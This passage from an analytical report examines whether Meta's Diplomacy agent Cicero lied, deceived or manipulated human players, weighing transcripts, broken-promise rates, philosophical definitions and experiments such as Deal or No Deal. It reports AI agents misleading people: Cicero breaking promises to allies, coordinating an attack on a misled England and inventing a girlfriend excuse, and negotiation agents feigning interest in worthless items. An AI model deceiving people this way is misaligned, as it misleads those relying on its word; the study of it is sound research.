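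People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. This exaggerates the gap, because people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. People told Cicero 273 lies in 5,151 messages, or 5.3%, and told each other 45 lies in 2,276 messages, or 2.0%, which is still a large difference. The researchers attribute this to people believing that Cicero would not hold a grudge, as Mowshowitz had expected of players who knew what they were facing.

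Reading the messages afterward doesn't reliably reveal lies either. Experts judged messages from four of the games and recognized three of the 75 that senders had marked as lies. They also considered 13 other messages to be lies that the senders had not marked, perhaps because those players meant what they wrote and changed their minds later. Anyone who judges a player's honesty from messages and orders alone faces the same difficulty.

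### Comparison with ordinary human lying

*It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), by Denis Peskov and colleagues, provides the standard data on how much people lie in Diplomacy when no machine is involved. The players of 12 games marked each message as truthful or a lie when they sent it. According to the count in *Should I Trust You?*, they marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%.

The 4.9% can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.76%, because it counts statements on any subject that the senders knew to be false, while Cicero's figure counts moves that didn't happen. *Should I Trust You?* sorted the human lies by keyword and found that only 286, or 1.7% of all messages, concerned moves. The rest included false excuses, feigned loyalty and a large group that fit no category. Even a perfect detector of broken promises about moves would miss about two thirds of the lies that people admit to.

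This matters more for Cicero than for people, because the broken-commitment rate mostly covers what Cicero says about its own moves, where its design kept it most honest. The rate largely omits subjects that Cicero's safeguards didn't cover, such as alliances and third players.

Better detectors have not yet closed this gap. The classifier in *Should I Trust You?* looks for offers that are too good to be true. It estimates what the recipient would gain if the sender kept a proposed bargain, what the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and what the sender would gain if the recipient went along. On 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, 95% of the messages it flagged were lies, but it found only 24% of the lies. Most of the lies it missed contained no proposal it could turn into moves. A version of Llama 3 that judged the messages directly found 55% of the lies but labeled nearly half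 of all messages deceptive.

No study has reported a lying rate for Cicero that can be compared with the 4.9%, because Cicero could not mark its own messages as the players did. The closest substitute would be to compare each message with Cicero's intent when it sent the message, which would separate messages that contradicted its plan from promises it later dropped. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents to measure persuasion but did not publish this comparison.

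## The transcripts behind the charge of deception

The dispute about Cicero's honesty began before anyone had counted how often it broke its promises. It concerns two short statements by Cicero's makers and four episodes from its games with people. In a preprint released in August 2023 and published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024, Park and colleagues wrote that Cicero planned deceptions in advance, broke its deals and told outright lies.

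### What Cicero's makers claimed

The phrase "largely honest and helpful" comes from the discussion at the end of Meta's paper in *Science*. Brown and colleagues wrote there that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that they had reached human-level performance while using the planner to keep Cicero's dialogue largely honest. The sentence covers Cicero's messages but not whether its later orders would match them. "Largely" allows for exceptions, and the researchers didn't report how often messages contradicted Cicero's plans, so critics had no number to check.

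The other phrase, "never intentionally backstab", comes from the tweet in which Mike Lewis said that all of Cicero's messages matched its current plans. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later critique of both sides, also quotes his next sentence, "However, sometimes it changes its mind".

Park and colleagues attribute the phrase to Cicero's developers and interpret it to mean that Cicero would not attack its allies. Lewis had claimed less than that, since Cicero could still attack an ally if its plan changed after the last friendly message. The critics' article in The Conversation also quotes the phrase without Lewis's qualification, although their paper does argue against the defense that Cicero had changed its mind.

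They also cite Meta's statement that it trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, although Meta used that subset to train only the labeling model, not the language model.

Journalists, by contrast, exaggerated Cicero's honesty. Vice reported that the designers had made it "totally honest", a stronger claim than those in the paper or the tweet.

Park and colleagues judge Cicero on whether it makes commitments honestly and then keeps them. They cite the North Sea episode as an example of a dishonest commitment, and the agreements with England and Russia as examples of commitments Cicero broke.

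### France, Germany and the North Sea

The most serious case comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. According to Park and colleagues, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. *We need to talk about Cicero* adds that Cicero first asked Germany which of them should move in, and later told Germany that England thought it had Cicero's support.

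A promise like this can decide a battle. Suppose England has a fleet in the North Sea and Germany attacks it with one supporting unit. If France supports the English fleet, the strengths are equal and the fleet stays. Without that support, England loses the sea by two to one. England may also send other units elsewhere if it expects French help.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the episode, because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. The sequence of messages does rule out the simplest innocent explanation, that Cicero made the promise in good faith and later found a better plan. But the plan could have changed twice. Cicero replanned after every message it sent or received, so England's messages might have shifted it to a defensive order and Germany's might have shifted it back.

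*We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. It is less absurd as a description of the mechanism, because conversation determines Cicero's choice whenever two actions have nearly the same value. The plan may not have needed to change, since separate machines wrote to England and Germany and could have been working from different plans.

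What matters for the charge of premeditation is which order Cicero was planning when it wrote to England.

| Cicero's planned order at that moment | What this would mean for the promise |
|---|---|
| Support the English fleet in the North Sea | It matched the plan, which then changed |
| Attack the North Sea or support Germany's attack | It contradicted the plan, and the filters missed it |
| Something unrelated to the North Sea | It had no order behind it, and the language model probably imitated what people say in such a conversation |

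If Cicero was planning anything other than the support, its promise for that turn was false from the start. That would contradict Lewis's statement that every message matched the current plan. A false promise still wouldn't show that Cicero had devised it to trick England, because the planner chose orders and had no step for devising lies. The value filter could have made Cicero more likely to send such a promise, since it favored messages that led the recipient to make moves convenient for Cicero.

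Park and colleagues define deception by its pattern and results, without requiring that an AI system have beliefs or goals. But they also write that Cicero never intended to keep this commitment. That is a claim about its plan at the time, which the sequence of messages alone can't establish.

The remark to Germany about what England thought is the strongest evidence for the charge of deception. When the language model wrote it, its input included Cicero's conversations with all six opponents, and therefore the promise to England. The model had also learned from human players, some of whom presumably told an accomplice that the victim suspected nothing. The remark therefore doesn't prove that Cicero made the promise in order to break it. But by then England was relying on a promise that Cicero no longer intended to keep, and Cicero used that reliance to coordinate the attack instead of telling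 England that its plans had changed.

The account covers the messages but not the orders that followed. In a summary posted on the Alignment Forum, Park, Goldstein and colleagues write that repeated deception helped Cicero win this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. How much the deception contributed to that margin is a guess, because Cicero was a strong player and nobody can replay the game without the promise.

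### A demilitarized zone with England

Cicero was also playing France when it agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both players promise to keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England.

Here the promise came first, so a changed plan is a natural explanation, but imitation could also explain it. *We need to talk about Cicero* relays a reader's suggestion that a message such as "I will keep Gal a DMZ" (a promise to stay out of Galicia) may be only what successful players tend to write in that position, not a commitment. This would be especially plausible for an agreement covering several turns, because Cicero's planner chose orders only for the current one. There is little sign of planned deceit, since nothing in the account suggests that Cicero was already preparing the attack when it agreed to the zone.

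Park and colleagues call the episode a betrayal. Strictly, a proposal to Germany does not yet break a commitment, and they don't say whether French units entered the zone.

*We need to talk about Cicero* objects that their standard is too strict, because it would make every change of mind dishonest. In the author's example, someone who agrees to share a flat and then gets a dream job in another town can fairly withdraw by telling the prospective flatmate right away, but not by saying nothing for weeks. Cicero's behavior was closer to saying nothing, since it took its new plan to Germany while its old agreement with England still stood. The author also says that Cicero never gave such warnings, but provides no count to support this. Cicero had no mechanism that required it to give them.

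### Austria's attack on Russia

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. The person playing Russia asked why, and remarked that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab" it.

In this message, Cicero says it attacked preemptively because it expected to be the next victim. If that were true, the attack would be a change of plan. Park and colleagues present the message as Cicero explaining its deception, but Cicero doesn't admit to deceiving anyone in it.

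It is hard to tell whether Cicero's explanation for its attack was true. Its planner predicted each opponent's moves and may have predicted a Russian attack. However, intents contained orders but no reasons, so the language model had to compose an answer from the board, the conversation and what people say after a stab. Blaming the victim's likely treachery is an obvious thing to say, so the answer is poor evidence about why Cicero attacked, whichever side cites it.

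The agreement itself raises the same problem as the demilitarized zone. A player can sincerely promise not to attack, then find several turns later that keeping the promise would weaken their position. Without knowing what Cicero was planning when it agreed, one can say that it broke its word but not that it lied.

Meta saw such explanations as a strength. According to Vice, the company claimed in a video that Cicero apologized for its more aggressive conquests and explained the tactics behind them, and that this helped it work with former enemies later. The critics saw these explanations as a deceiver's justifications. Cicero stood to benefit if Russia believed its explanation, and neither the intents nor the filters could establish that it had given the real reason.

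### The phone call

In the last case, Meta's infrastructure went down for ten minutes while Cicero was playing a game as France. When Cicero returned, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Readers can tell that this statement was false without knowing Cicero's plans. It also has the clearest explanation, which is that the language model imitated the small talk of human players, and Brown and colleagues' list of blocked terms didn't catch this message.

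The excuse is very unlikely to have been a planned lie, because the planner handled only orders for armies and fleets. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem more human. That is possible, but helping once doesn't show that Cicero produced the message for that purpose. The example is good evidence that Cicero could state falsehoods fluently, but little evidence of whether it schemed.

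### What the released data can settle

Records of Cicero's intents would settle much of this. In the North Sea game, for example, they would show which order Cicero was planning when it made its promise to England.

Neither Park and colleagues nor *We need to talk about Cicero* cites such a record. The game file in Park and colleagues' references shows France's conversations with England, Germany and Russia. Meta's other public deposit for the paper, by Brown and colleagues, is a 52.7-megabyte archive of data for the figures and tables, and its description doesn't mention intents.

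The conversations shown for the North Sea game leave out three of Cicero's six opponents. This may be because Meta had asked players for permission to publish their exchanges. A message from Italy, Austria or Turkey could have changed the French plan between the promise and the attack, and a reader of the other three conversations would not see it.

Meta AI released Cicero's code and offered researchers access to the model on request, so someone could also load the position and the conversations up to the promise, run the planner many times, and count how often it chose to support England. Planning involves random sampling, so this would give probabilities instead of the actual plan, and the missing conversations might shift them. Still, if the planner almost never chose to support England, the changed-plan explanation would be much weaker. If it switched back and forth between the two orders,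 Park and colleagues' main argument would fail.

Michael Chen, one of the critics, did run what their paper calls fact-finding experiments on Cicero. Their published case relies on the messages.

### Replies from Meta and the team

The team gave its most specific defense before the accusation, in a Reddit session in December 2022. MetaAI_Official said that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys trust, and Andrew Goff said that one could see that Cicero "meant" its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan.

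Unlike outside critics of the transcripts, Goff had seen the system's internal workings, so his testimony is useful. But he was speaking about Cicero in general, eight months before Park and colleagues published their cases. His account also can't explain every message, because the team acknowledged in its own paper that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans when it sent them. Those messages might still count as accidents, but a later change of plan wouldn't explain them.

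Meta replied to the accusation in May 2024, in a statement to the news agency AFP. According to Philstar's *AI systems are already deceiving us and thats problem experts warn* (2024), the company called Cicero "purely a research project", said it had no plans to use the research or its lessons in its products, and did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions. That is not an admission, and a company may have little reason to argue with critics about a two-year-old board game experiment. But Meta's public reply offered no alternative account of the North Sea messages.

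Courthouse News commented that, if the critics were right, it was unclear whether Meta had lied or Cicero had begun to act dishonestly on its own. A less dramatic possibility is that the team accurately described its rule as a match between each message and the plan at that moment, but readers took it as a promise that Cicero would be a faithful ally. *We need to talk about Cicero* suspects that the team was willfully naive about this gap, but considers it very unlikely that the team noticed all the incidents and chose to leave them out of Meta's paper, since the team released the transcripts.

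### Honesty as a way to win

The team always presented Cicero's honesty as a tactic, not only as a moral achievement. Meta AI's project page includes a video called "Using honesty as a tactic". Goff told Vice that in his own games, if he openly admits that he is attacking someone, that player will believe him later when he says he won't attack.

On this account, telling the truth about hostile plans makes friendly promises more credible. But Cicero broke friendly promises to England and Russia. A player who trusted Cicero because it was candid about its attacks would have been more vulnerable when it broke a promise of peace. Cicero couldn't consider this harm when it chose its orders.

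*We need to talk about Cicero* takes the opposite view, that a player who deceives occasionally will beat one who never does. It quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, saying that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless". It also argues that Cicero's mixture of honesty and deception must have been close to the best, because Cicero won so often. This doesn't follow, because Cicero could have won through strong moves despite a poor mixture, and its language model never learned from the results of its conversations. Meta's paper doesn't settle the matter either, because it reports no games in which people faced a version of Cicero that was free to lie.

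### Four cases and 5,277 messages

Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. Park and colleagues report finding many examples of deception in the transcripts, and conclude that Cicero showed "a clear pattern" of failing to keep its commitments. They describe four cases and call the North Sea messages "selected". For two of the four, the attack on Russia and the phone call, they cite tweets from 2022. One was by Haydn Belfield, who thought Cicero had manipulated or deceived Russia. The phone call was posted, with a "lol", by Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's makers.

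Their paper also states that the project began as a critique of Meta's honesty claim. It is reasonable to search for counterexamples to a claim one doubts, but the results can't show how common they are. One clear case of a deliberate backstab would refute Lewis's "never". But "largely honest" and the critics' own "systematically" are claims about frequency, and testing them requires counting the promises Cicero kept as well as those it broke.

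The rates of broken commitments that Wongkamjan and colleagues detected in their later games give a rough idea of what to expect. If these rates had applied in the league,

5,277 × 0.0076 ≈ 40 broken commitments at Cicero's rate

5,277 × 0.015 ≈ 79 at the human rate

The real numbers may well differ, because the later games had longer turns, the players knew about Cicero, and the detector made many errors. The calculation still shows why a few striking cases can't settle the charge of deception. A system that broke half as many promises per message as people do would still have left dozens of broken promises for critics to find.

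*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes research on scheming AI for relying on anecdotes. This objection applies to Park and colleagues' claims about Cicero's general tendencies and to their confidence about what it intended. It is weaker against the simpler claim that Cicero misled people, because these episodes happened in games with real players, no experimenter prompted Cicero to deceive anyone, and others can read the messages.

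The same transcripts could support a fairer test, because they also contain the promises that people made to Cicero. Researchers could draw promises at random from both sides of each conversation, remove the names, and have experts check them against the orders. This would compare Cicero with its actual opponents, under the same time limits and in games where nobody knew that one player was a machine. It would show how often each side broke its promises, and whether the critics' examples were typical, but not what either side intended.

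### The decision to hide Cicero's identity

Cicero's 82 opponents also did not know that one of the players was a machine. The researchers chose to withhold this fact, which had nothing to do with Cicero's plans, and their choice needs to be assessed separately from anything Cicero wrote.

webDiplomacy gives its users a general warning that the site takes part in AI research and that certain game modes include AI agents. But Brown and colleagues did not explicitly tell players in a given league game that they were facing one. According to their supplement, they wanted to test whether Cicero could pass as human and to make a fair comparison. They expected that players who were told would look for the bot and then be biased for or against working with it, especially in a study comparing people with AI.

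The later games support this concern, since people who knew that Cicero was playing lied to it more than to each other. If the league's players had been told about Cicero, the results would have reflected their attitudes toward it as well as its ability to negotiate.

After the experiments, the team told all the participants that they had played with an AI, asked for consent to publish their exchanges, and offered ways to contact the researchers. Players could then decide whether their messages were published, but it was too late for them to choose whether to negotiate with a machine.

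The no-press tournament that Diplodocus won took a middle course, in which players knew that each game included a bot but not which player it was. The same arrangement in the league would have let people decide whether to take part, but some of them would have hunted for the bot. It would also have spoiled the test of whether Cicero could pass as human among players with no particular reason to suspect a bot.

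The supplement mentions laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings as one protection against misuse of the technology. Park and colleagues recommend such laws more broadly. Meta's experiment was neither commercial nor political, so the team didn't break the laws it cited, but its players were in the position such laws are meant to prevent.

The experiment's secrecy also limited how honest Cicero could be. When the player asked where France had been for ten minutes, a truthful answer would have mentioned that Meta's servers had failed, which might have revealed the experiment.

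## Whether the behaviour counts as lying, deception or manipulation

The two sides define honesty differently, so even a complete record of Cicero's plans would not fully settle the dispute. For Meta's team, honesty meant that each message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. Park and colleagues also expect Cicero to keep its promises. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether deception requires intent.

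Four simplified cases show where the definitions differ. In the first three, Cicero is playing Italy and has an army in Tyrolia, next to Vienna, an undefended Austrian supply center.

- Abandoned promise: Cicero tells Austria that the army will stay in Tyrolia, and plans to keep it there. It later switches to attacking Vienna without telling Austria.
- False promise: Cicero sends the same message while already planning the attack.
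- Silent attack: Cicero has promised nothing, plans to attack Vienna and doesn't mention it.
- Invented girlfriend: Cicero explains an absence by saying that it is on the phone with its girlfriend.

### Lying

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out a traditional one. A person lies if they

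- make a statement
- to another person,
- believe the statement to be false, and
- intend the other person to believe it.

A statement doesn't have to be false to be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. Similarly, Cicero might promise to stay in Tyrolia while planning to attack, then drop the attack and stay. The promise would have contradicted its plan, but a count of broken commitments like the one by Wongkamjan and colleagues wouldn't include it.

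Under the traditional definition, the abandoned promise is not a lie, because Cicero was planning to keep it. The philosopher Charles Fried says that a statement carries an implicit promise that it is true, which a liar breaks as soon as he makes it. Cicero broke its promise to Austria only later. The silent attack is not a lie either, because Cicero made no statement about it. The false promise and the invented girlfriend are harder to classify, because they could be lies only if something in Cicero amounts to a belief and an intention.

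Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a more demanding definition in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. They hold that a speaker asserts something by stating it under conditions that the speaker believes justify the listener in concluding two things: that the speaker accepts the statement, and that the speaker intends to help convince the listener of that acceptance. They define a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false or not true, and consider it a breach of faith because the liar gains the victim's trust. No component of Cicero represents whether Austria has good reason to trust it, so Cicero could hardly lie in this sense.

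Thomas Carson's definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. A speaker lies if they make a false statement they don't believe, in a context where making it counts as guaranteeing that it is true, unless they think they aren't giving that guarantee. Cicero's statement about its invented girlfriend comes close to meeting this definition. But a system without beliefs doesn't believe anything it says, so an ordinary mistake about a fleet's position would come just as close.

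### Deception

Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike a lie, deception has to succeed, and it doesn't require a statement. A person can deceive someone with a true remark, a question or silence. Cicero, playing England, asked Russia about an army in Norway without mentioning its planned move to the Barents Sea. This could have been deceptive, although a question isn't a statement and so can't be a lie.

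Chisholm and Feehan define deception much more broadly. Their definition includes letting someone keep a false belief or remain without a true one, and it doesn't require intent. Both the abandoned promise and the silent attack would count. Wongkamjan and colleagues similarly count an unannounced change of plan as deception, even without intent to deceive.

Many philosophers reject such broad definitions. One objection is that keeping someone ignorant is different from giving them a false belief. Another is that the definitions would count people who pass on an honest mistake as deceivers. To be honest in this broad sense, a player that replans after every message would have to tell anyone it had made a promise to whenever its plan changed in a way that mattered to them. This may be a reasonable standard for an ally, but it is far stricter than the one Meta's team had in mind.

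Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. This definition avoids the question of intention. They argue that it is hard to say whether AI systems have beliefs or desires. For reducing risk, they think the relevant question is whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

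The word "systematic" means that one false promise to Austria is not enough to count as deception. The false belief must also be a means to something else, and this requirement is harder to apply. Austria's mistaken belief that Vienna is safe helps Cicero take the city. But when a language model imitates small talk, the imitation succeeds whether or not anyone believes the girlfriend exists. Park and colleagues still count imitation as a form of deception, and give the example of language models repeating common misconceptions about health. If imitation counts, almost any habitual falsehood from a language model is deceptive, including many that serve no purpose.

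Nor can this definition support the charges that Cicero was a liar or planned its deceptions, because it leaves out beliefs and plans.

### A test for intention

Another approach defines belief and intention by behavior, so that researchers can test a machine for both. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use definitions that Ward and other colleagues developed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. One agent deceives another about a claim if

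- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision,
- the other agent falsely believes the claim, and
- it does not believe the claim itself.

An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose one policy over another. Intuitively, if the outcome were going to happen anyway, the agent wouldn't mind switching to the other policy.

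Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise weak. It can either defend or retreat. An attacker sees that choice but not the defender's strength, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets two points if it is not attacked and one point for doing what suits its strength, which is retreating if it is weak. If the attacker attacks only when the defender retreats, a weak defender's scores are

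defending: 2 + 0 = 2

retreating: 0 + 1 = 1

The weak defender therefore defends, and the attacker treats it as strong. If the attacker were never going to attack, the weak defender would retreat instead, because it would get three points for doing so. This shows that it defends to prevent an attack, so it is deceiving the attacker.

The same test applies to Cicero's value filter, which compares candidate messages by their predicted effect on the recipient's orders. In the silent attack, the filter may remove a message announcing the attack because Austria would then be more likely to defend Vienna. If Austria were certain to leave Vienna empty, all the candidates would have the same value and the filter would remove none. The filter therefore withholds the warning to influence Austria's decision. Austria acts as though no attack is coming and would have defended Vienna if it had expected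 one. Cicero's planner assumes that the attack will happen. All three conditions hold, so withholding the warning is deception.

That conclusion is less damning than it sounds, because by the same reasoning most successful surprise attacks are deceptive. It also applies only in the minority of cases where the filter acts. The language model doesn't meet the test for intention, because it doesn't choose its words for their effect on Austria. If it produced a false promise by imitation, the promise would count as intentional only if the filter made Cicero more likely to send it by removing less useful alternatives.

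The abandoned promise fits the framework poorly because Sahbane and colleagues study only one-step games. Cicero planned to keep the promise when it made it, so the third condition did not hold at that point. The condition holds once the plan changes. If the filter then removes a correction, the silence is deceptive in the same way as the silent attack.

Under this definition, influencing someone is not in itself deceptive. In a second game, one player sees a number and sends a signal to another, who bets on what the number is. An honest signal determines the bet but creates no false belief. When Sahbane and colleagues trained the first player to ignore its influence on the bet, it learned nothing, because influence was its only way to score. When they blocked only deceptive policies, it learned to report the number honestly. Cicero can also influence players honestly, for example by offering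 Austria real support into Munich.

### What Cicero has in place of beliefs and intentions

Cicero's planned order is the best candidate for a belief, but only about its own next move. The planner and the value filter both assume that Cicero will carry out this order. If the order is to attack Vienna, one can reasonably say that Cicero treats a promise to stay in Tyrolia as false. But it doesn't label the promise true or false, even when it checks the message against the plan. Cicero has no planned order to compare with claims about a girlfriend or about what France told Germany.

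In Meta's paper, "intent" refers to orders, which Bakhtin and colleagues used as an approximation of a message's purpose. A human liar usually intends the listener to believe something, and the paper's use of the word isn't evidence that Cicero had that kind of intent.

The predicted effect of a message is a better candidate for an intention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, summarize a definition by Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if

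- it could have acted differently,
- it can observe whether the result occurs,
- it foresees that its action will cause the result, and
- the result benefits it.

The value filter fits these conditions well. It has eight messages to choose from. For each one, it predicts the recipient's orders and calculates what those orders would be worth to Cicero. Cicero then sees the actual orders at the end of the turn. Carroll and colleagues note that such conditions are usually hard to verify because researchers can't readily access a system's goals or its model of the world. In Cicero, researchers can inspect both the predictions and the scores.

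The intended result is still a move, not a belief. Bakhtin and colleagues write that in their method "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs", but the method represents those beliefs as a prediction of what the recipient will do. The calculation also assumes that Austria doesn't know Cicero's planned order and so can't adapt to it, but it doesn't represent what Austria thinks.

A person who makes a false promise so that Austria will leave Vienna empty must at least foresee that Austria will believe it. Krstić (2023) argues in *Lying* that indirect intentions to deceive can be enough for a lie, which would cover a person who cared only about the empty city. Cicero can predict that Austria will leave Vienna empty without predicting that Austria will believe the promise. This makes no difference under the causal definition, because leaving Vienna empty is part of what it means for Austria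 to believe the promise, but under the traditional definition Cicero still lacks an intention about what Austria believes.

### Manipulation

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition of manipulation. They describe it in terms of four features:

- Incentive: influencing people increases the reward that a system receives during training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective.
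- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
- Harm: people would have been better off without the influence.

They treat deception as a special case, because manipulation doesn't have to involve false beliefs.

Cicero's incentive to influence other players came from the value filter, which the team added to the finished language model. The model's training did not reward it for influencing anyone. Carroll and colleagues also describe a structural incentive, which exists when a system can affect its own score through someone else's behavior. Cicero has this incentive because its messages can change another player's orders, and those orders change its expected score. This incentive would not be apparent from the language model's training alone.

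Covertness is harder to judge. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an attempt to influence them and meaningfully accepts it is being persuaded, not manipulated. When Cicero openly asks Italy for support into Munich, Italy knows what Cicero wants and can refuse. But when Cicero influences Austria by leaving out a warning, Austria can't accept or refuse the influence because it doesn't know about it.

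*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defined AI manipulation as covertly steering people toward an objective that is hidden from them. Every Diplomacy player knows that Italy wants more centers, but Austria doesn't know that Italy wants Vienna this turn. Under this definition, whether the silent attack is manipulative depends on which of these aims counts as Italy's objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against linking the two very closely.

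In Diplomacy, one player's gain is always someone else's loss, so harm is little help in distinguishing manipulation from ordinary play. The table therefore leaves out harm and compares the four cases under the main definitions.

| Case | Lying, traditional definition | Deception, causal definition | Deception, behavioral definition | Manipulation, if it requires intent and covertness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
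| Abandoned promise | No | Only if the filter later removed a correction | Yes, if part of a pattern that helps Cicero | Only if the filter later removed a correction |
| False promise | Only if Cicero's plan and predictions count as belief and intention | Only if the filter favored it | Yes, if part of a pattern that helps Cicero | Only if the filter favored it |
| Silent attack | No | Only if the filter removed a warning | Yes, if part of a pattern that creates false beliefs | Only if the filter removed a warning |
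| Invented girlfriend | Probably not, because Cicero has no belief about it | Only if the filter favored it | Yes, if part of a pattern and imitation counts | Only if the filter favored it |

Several of these answers depend on what the filter did, which a transcript can't show. A log of the messages it rejected would help settle them.

### Bluffing under the rules

Cicero's defenders can argue that lying is part of Diplomacy, so players have no grounds to complain. The psychologist Paul Ekman similarly doesn't consider a bluff in poker a lie, because the rules notify players that deception will occur. *The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as deception, but permissible deception in poker. It argues that this permission doesn't extend to everyday life, where people don't know that bluffing is part of the game.

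Poker is an imperfect comparison because a player can bluff with a bet alone, which isn't a statement and so couldn't be a lie under the traditional definition. A promise to stay in Tyrolia is a statement, and it works only if Austria at least partly believes it.

Carson's example of two hardened negotiators is closer. Both routinely misstate the highest price they would pay, and each knows the other does too. Carson argues that neither guarantees the truth of such statements, so they are not lies. Don Fallis reaches a similar result in *What is Lying?*, where he defines lying as saying something you believe to be false when you believe that a norm against doing so is in effect. He later revised this definition to deal with counterexamples such as irony. Roy Sorensen disagrees and considers the negotiators' statements bald-faced lies, which everyone involved knows to be false.

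Are Diplomacy players like these negotiators? Diplomacy World's *How to Lie*, an article from the game's hobby press, quotes a rule that players are not bound by anything they say. According to the article, many players unwisely take this as a reason to lie at every opportunity. But the rule only means that nobody will enforce a promise, not that players should expect falsehoods.

Evidence from actual games suggests that a norm against lying still applies in Diplomacy, though in a weakened form. In the data from *It Takes Two to Lie*, players readily labelled some of their own messages as lies, but only about one in twenty. Bakhtin and colleagues also write that success in Diplomacy requires building trust, even though the game encourages players not to trust anyone. A deliberately false promise between two people is still a lie, although the rules allow it and other players may forgive it.

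The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made consent part of his definition of lying. He held that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely, and that someone who has agreed to hear untruths about a subject has given up that right. If joining a game of Diplomacy counts as such an agreement, a false promise about Vienna is not a lie under his definition. Critics find this kind of definition too lax because it excuses deceptive statements by not calling them lies.

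The rules of Diplomacy are a good defense against the charge that Cicero wronged its opponents by misleading them about its moves. But they do not support Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest, because any false promises it made would be dishonest even if the rules permitted them.

### Consent to deceit about being human

A player who consents to false promises about Vienna has not obviously consented to being misled about whether an opponent is a person. Even for Grotius, consent covers only the matters on which someone has agreed to hear untruths. Diplomacy players accept that others may conceal their plans, feign loyalty and invent excuses, because these are familiar ways of playing. The rules they accepted cover what players may say to each other, but not the possibility that a player is a machine.

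The league's anonymity is the best argument that players consented to playing against an AI, but it doesn't establish that they did. Players could not see each other's usernames, and agreeing not to know which person they were playing doesn't imply agreeing to play an AI. webDiplomacy's general notice that certain game modes included AI agents doesn't settle the matter either, since a player could reasonably have concluded that other modes did not.

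Players also cared whether they were writing to a person or a machine. In the games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people knew that a machine was playing, and they marked a larger share of their messages as lies when writing to Cicero than when writing to each other. Under the traditional definition, one can lie only to someone one believes to be a person, so a message to an opponent they had correctly identified as a machine would not count as a lie. The players still called such messages lies, but they apparently felt less obliged to tell Cicero the truth. The league's players had not been told that a machine was playing, so they could not choose to treat it differently.

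The invented girlfriend combines both kinds of deceit. If a human player had made one up to excuse an absence, opponents might have treated it as an ordinary Diplomacy lie. But Cicero's excuse also strengthened the belief that the player behind France was human, and players had not agreed to be misled about that.

Whether the players were deceived into believing Cicero was human doesn't depend on whether a machine can have intentions. Meta's researchers knew that the players were likely to take Cicero for a human, and they deliberately withheld the truth until the experiment was over. They had scientific reasons for this, and saying nothing is not lying. But under any definition of deception that includes intentionally letting someone keep a false belief, the researchers deceived the players.

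## What makes agents deceive: evidence from other systems

Several features of Cicero could have led other players to false beliefs. It chose moves and messages for their effect on its score, nobody could enforce its promises, it learned to write from people who sometimes lied, and it predicted how each recipient would react. It was also very good at the game. All of these features were present in every league game, so Cicero's record can't show which mattered most. Other systems lack one or more of them, but few comparisons between systems change only one thing.

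### Training for results

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to bargain in English, five years before Lewis and others at Meta published Cicero. In each negotiation, two players divide a total of five to seven books, hats and balls. The items are worth ten points in total to each player, but the players value them differently and can't see each other's values. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

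The researchers first trained an agent to imitate people, using a collection of 5,808 human conversations. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily, so they tried two changes. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practiced against a fixed copy of the imitation agent and received its points as a reward. The other, called *rollouts*, changed how the agent chose what to write. It produced ten candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest value:

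value of a message = average over simulations of (points from the deal × probability of that deal given the conversation)

In one negotiation, an agent with both changes valued the two hats at five points each and everything else at zero. It first offered the ball in exchange for all the other items, including four books that were worthless to it. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted and got six points, while the agent got all ten.

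Lewis and colleagues found many cases where their agents feigned interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a "compromise". They concluded that the agents had learned to deceive without being designed to. The people in the training conversations were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would have been unlikely to deceive. The agents that pursued points had the same network and human data, so the objective is the natural explanation for the deception.

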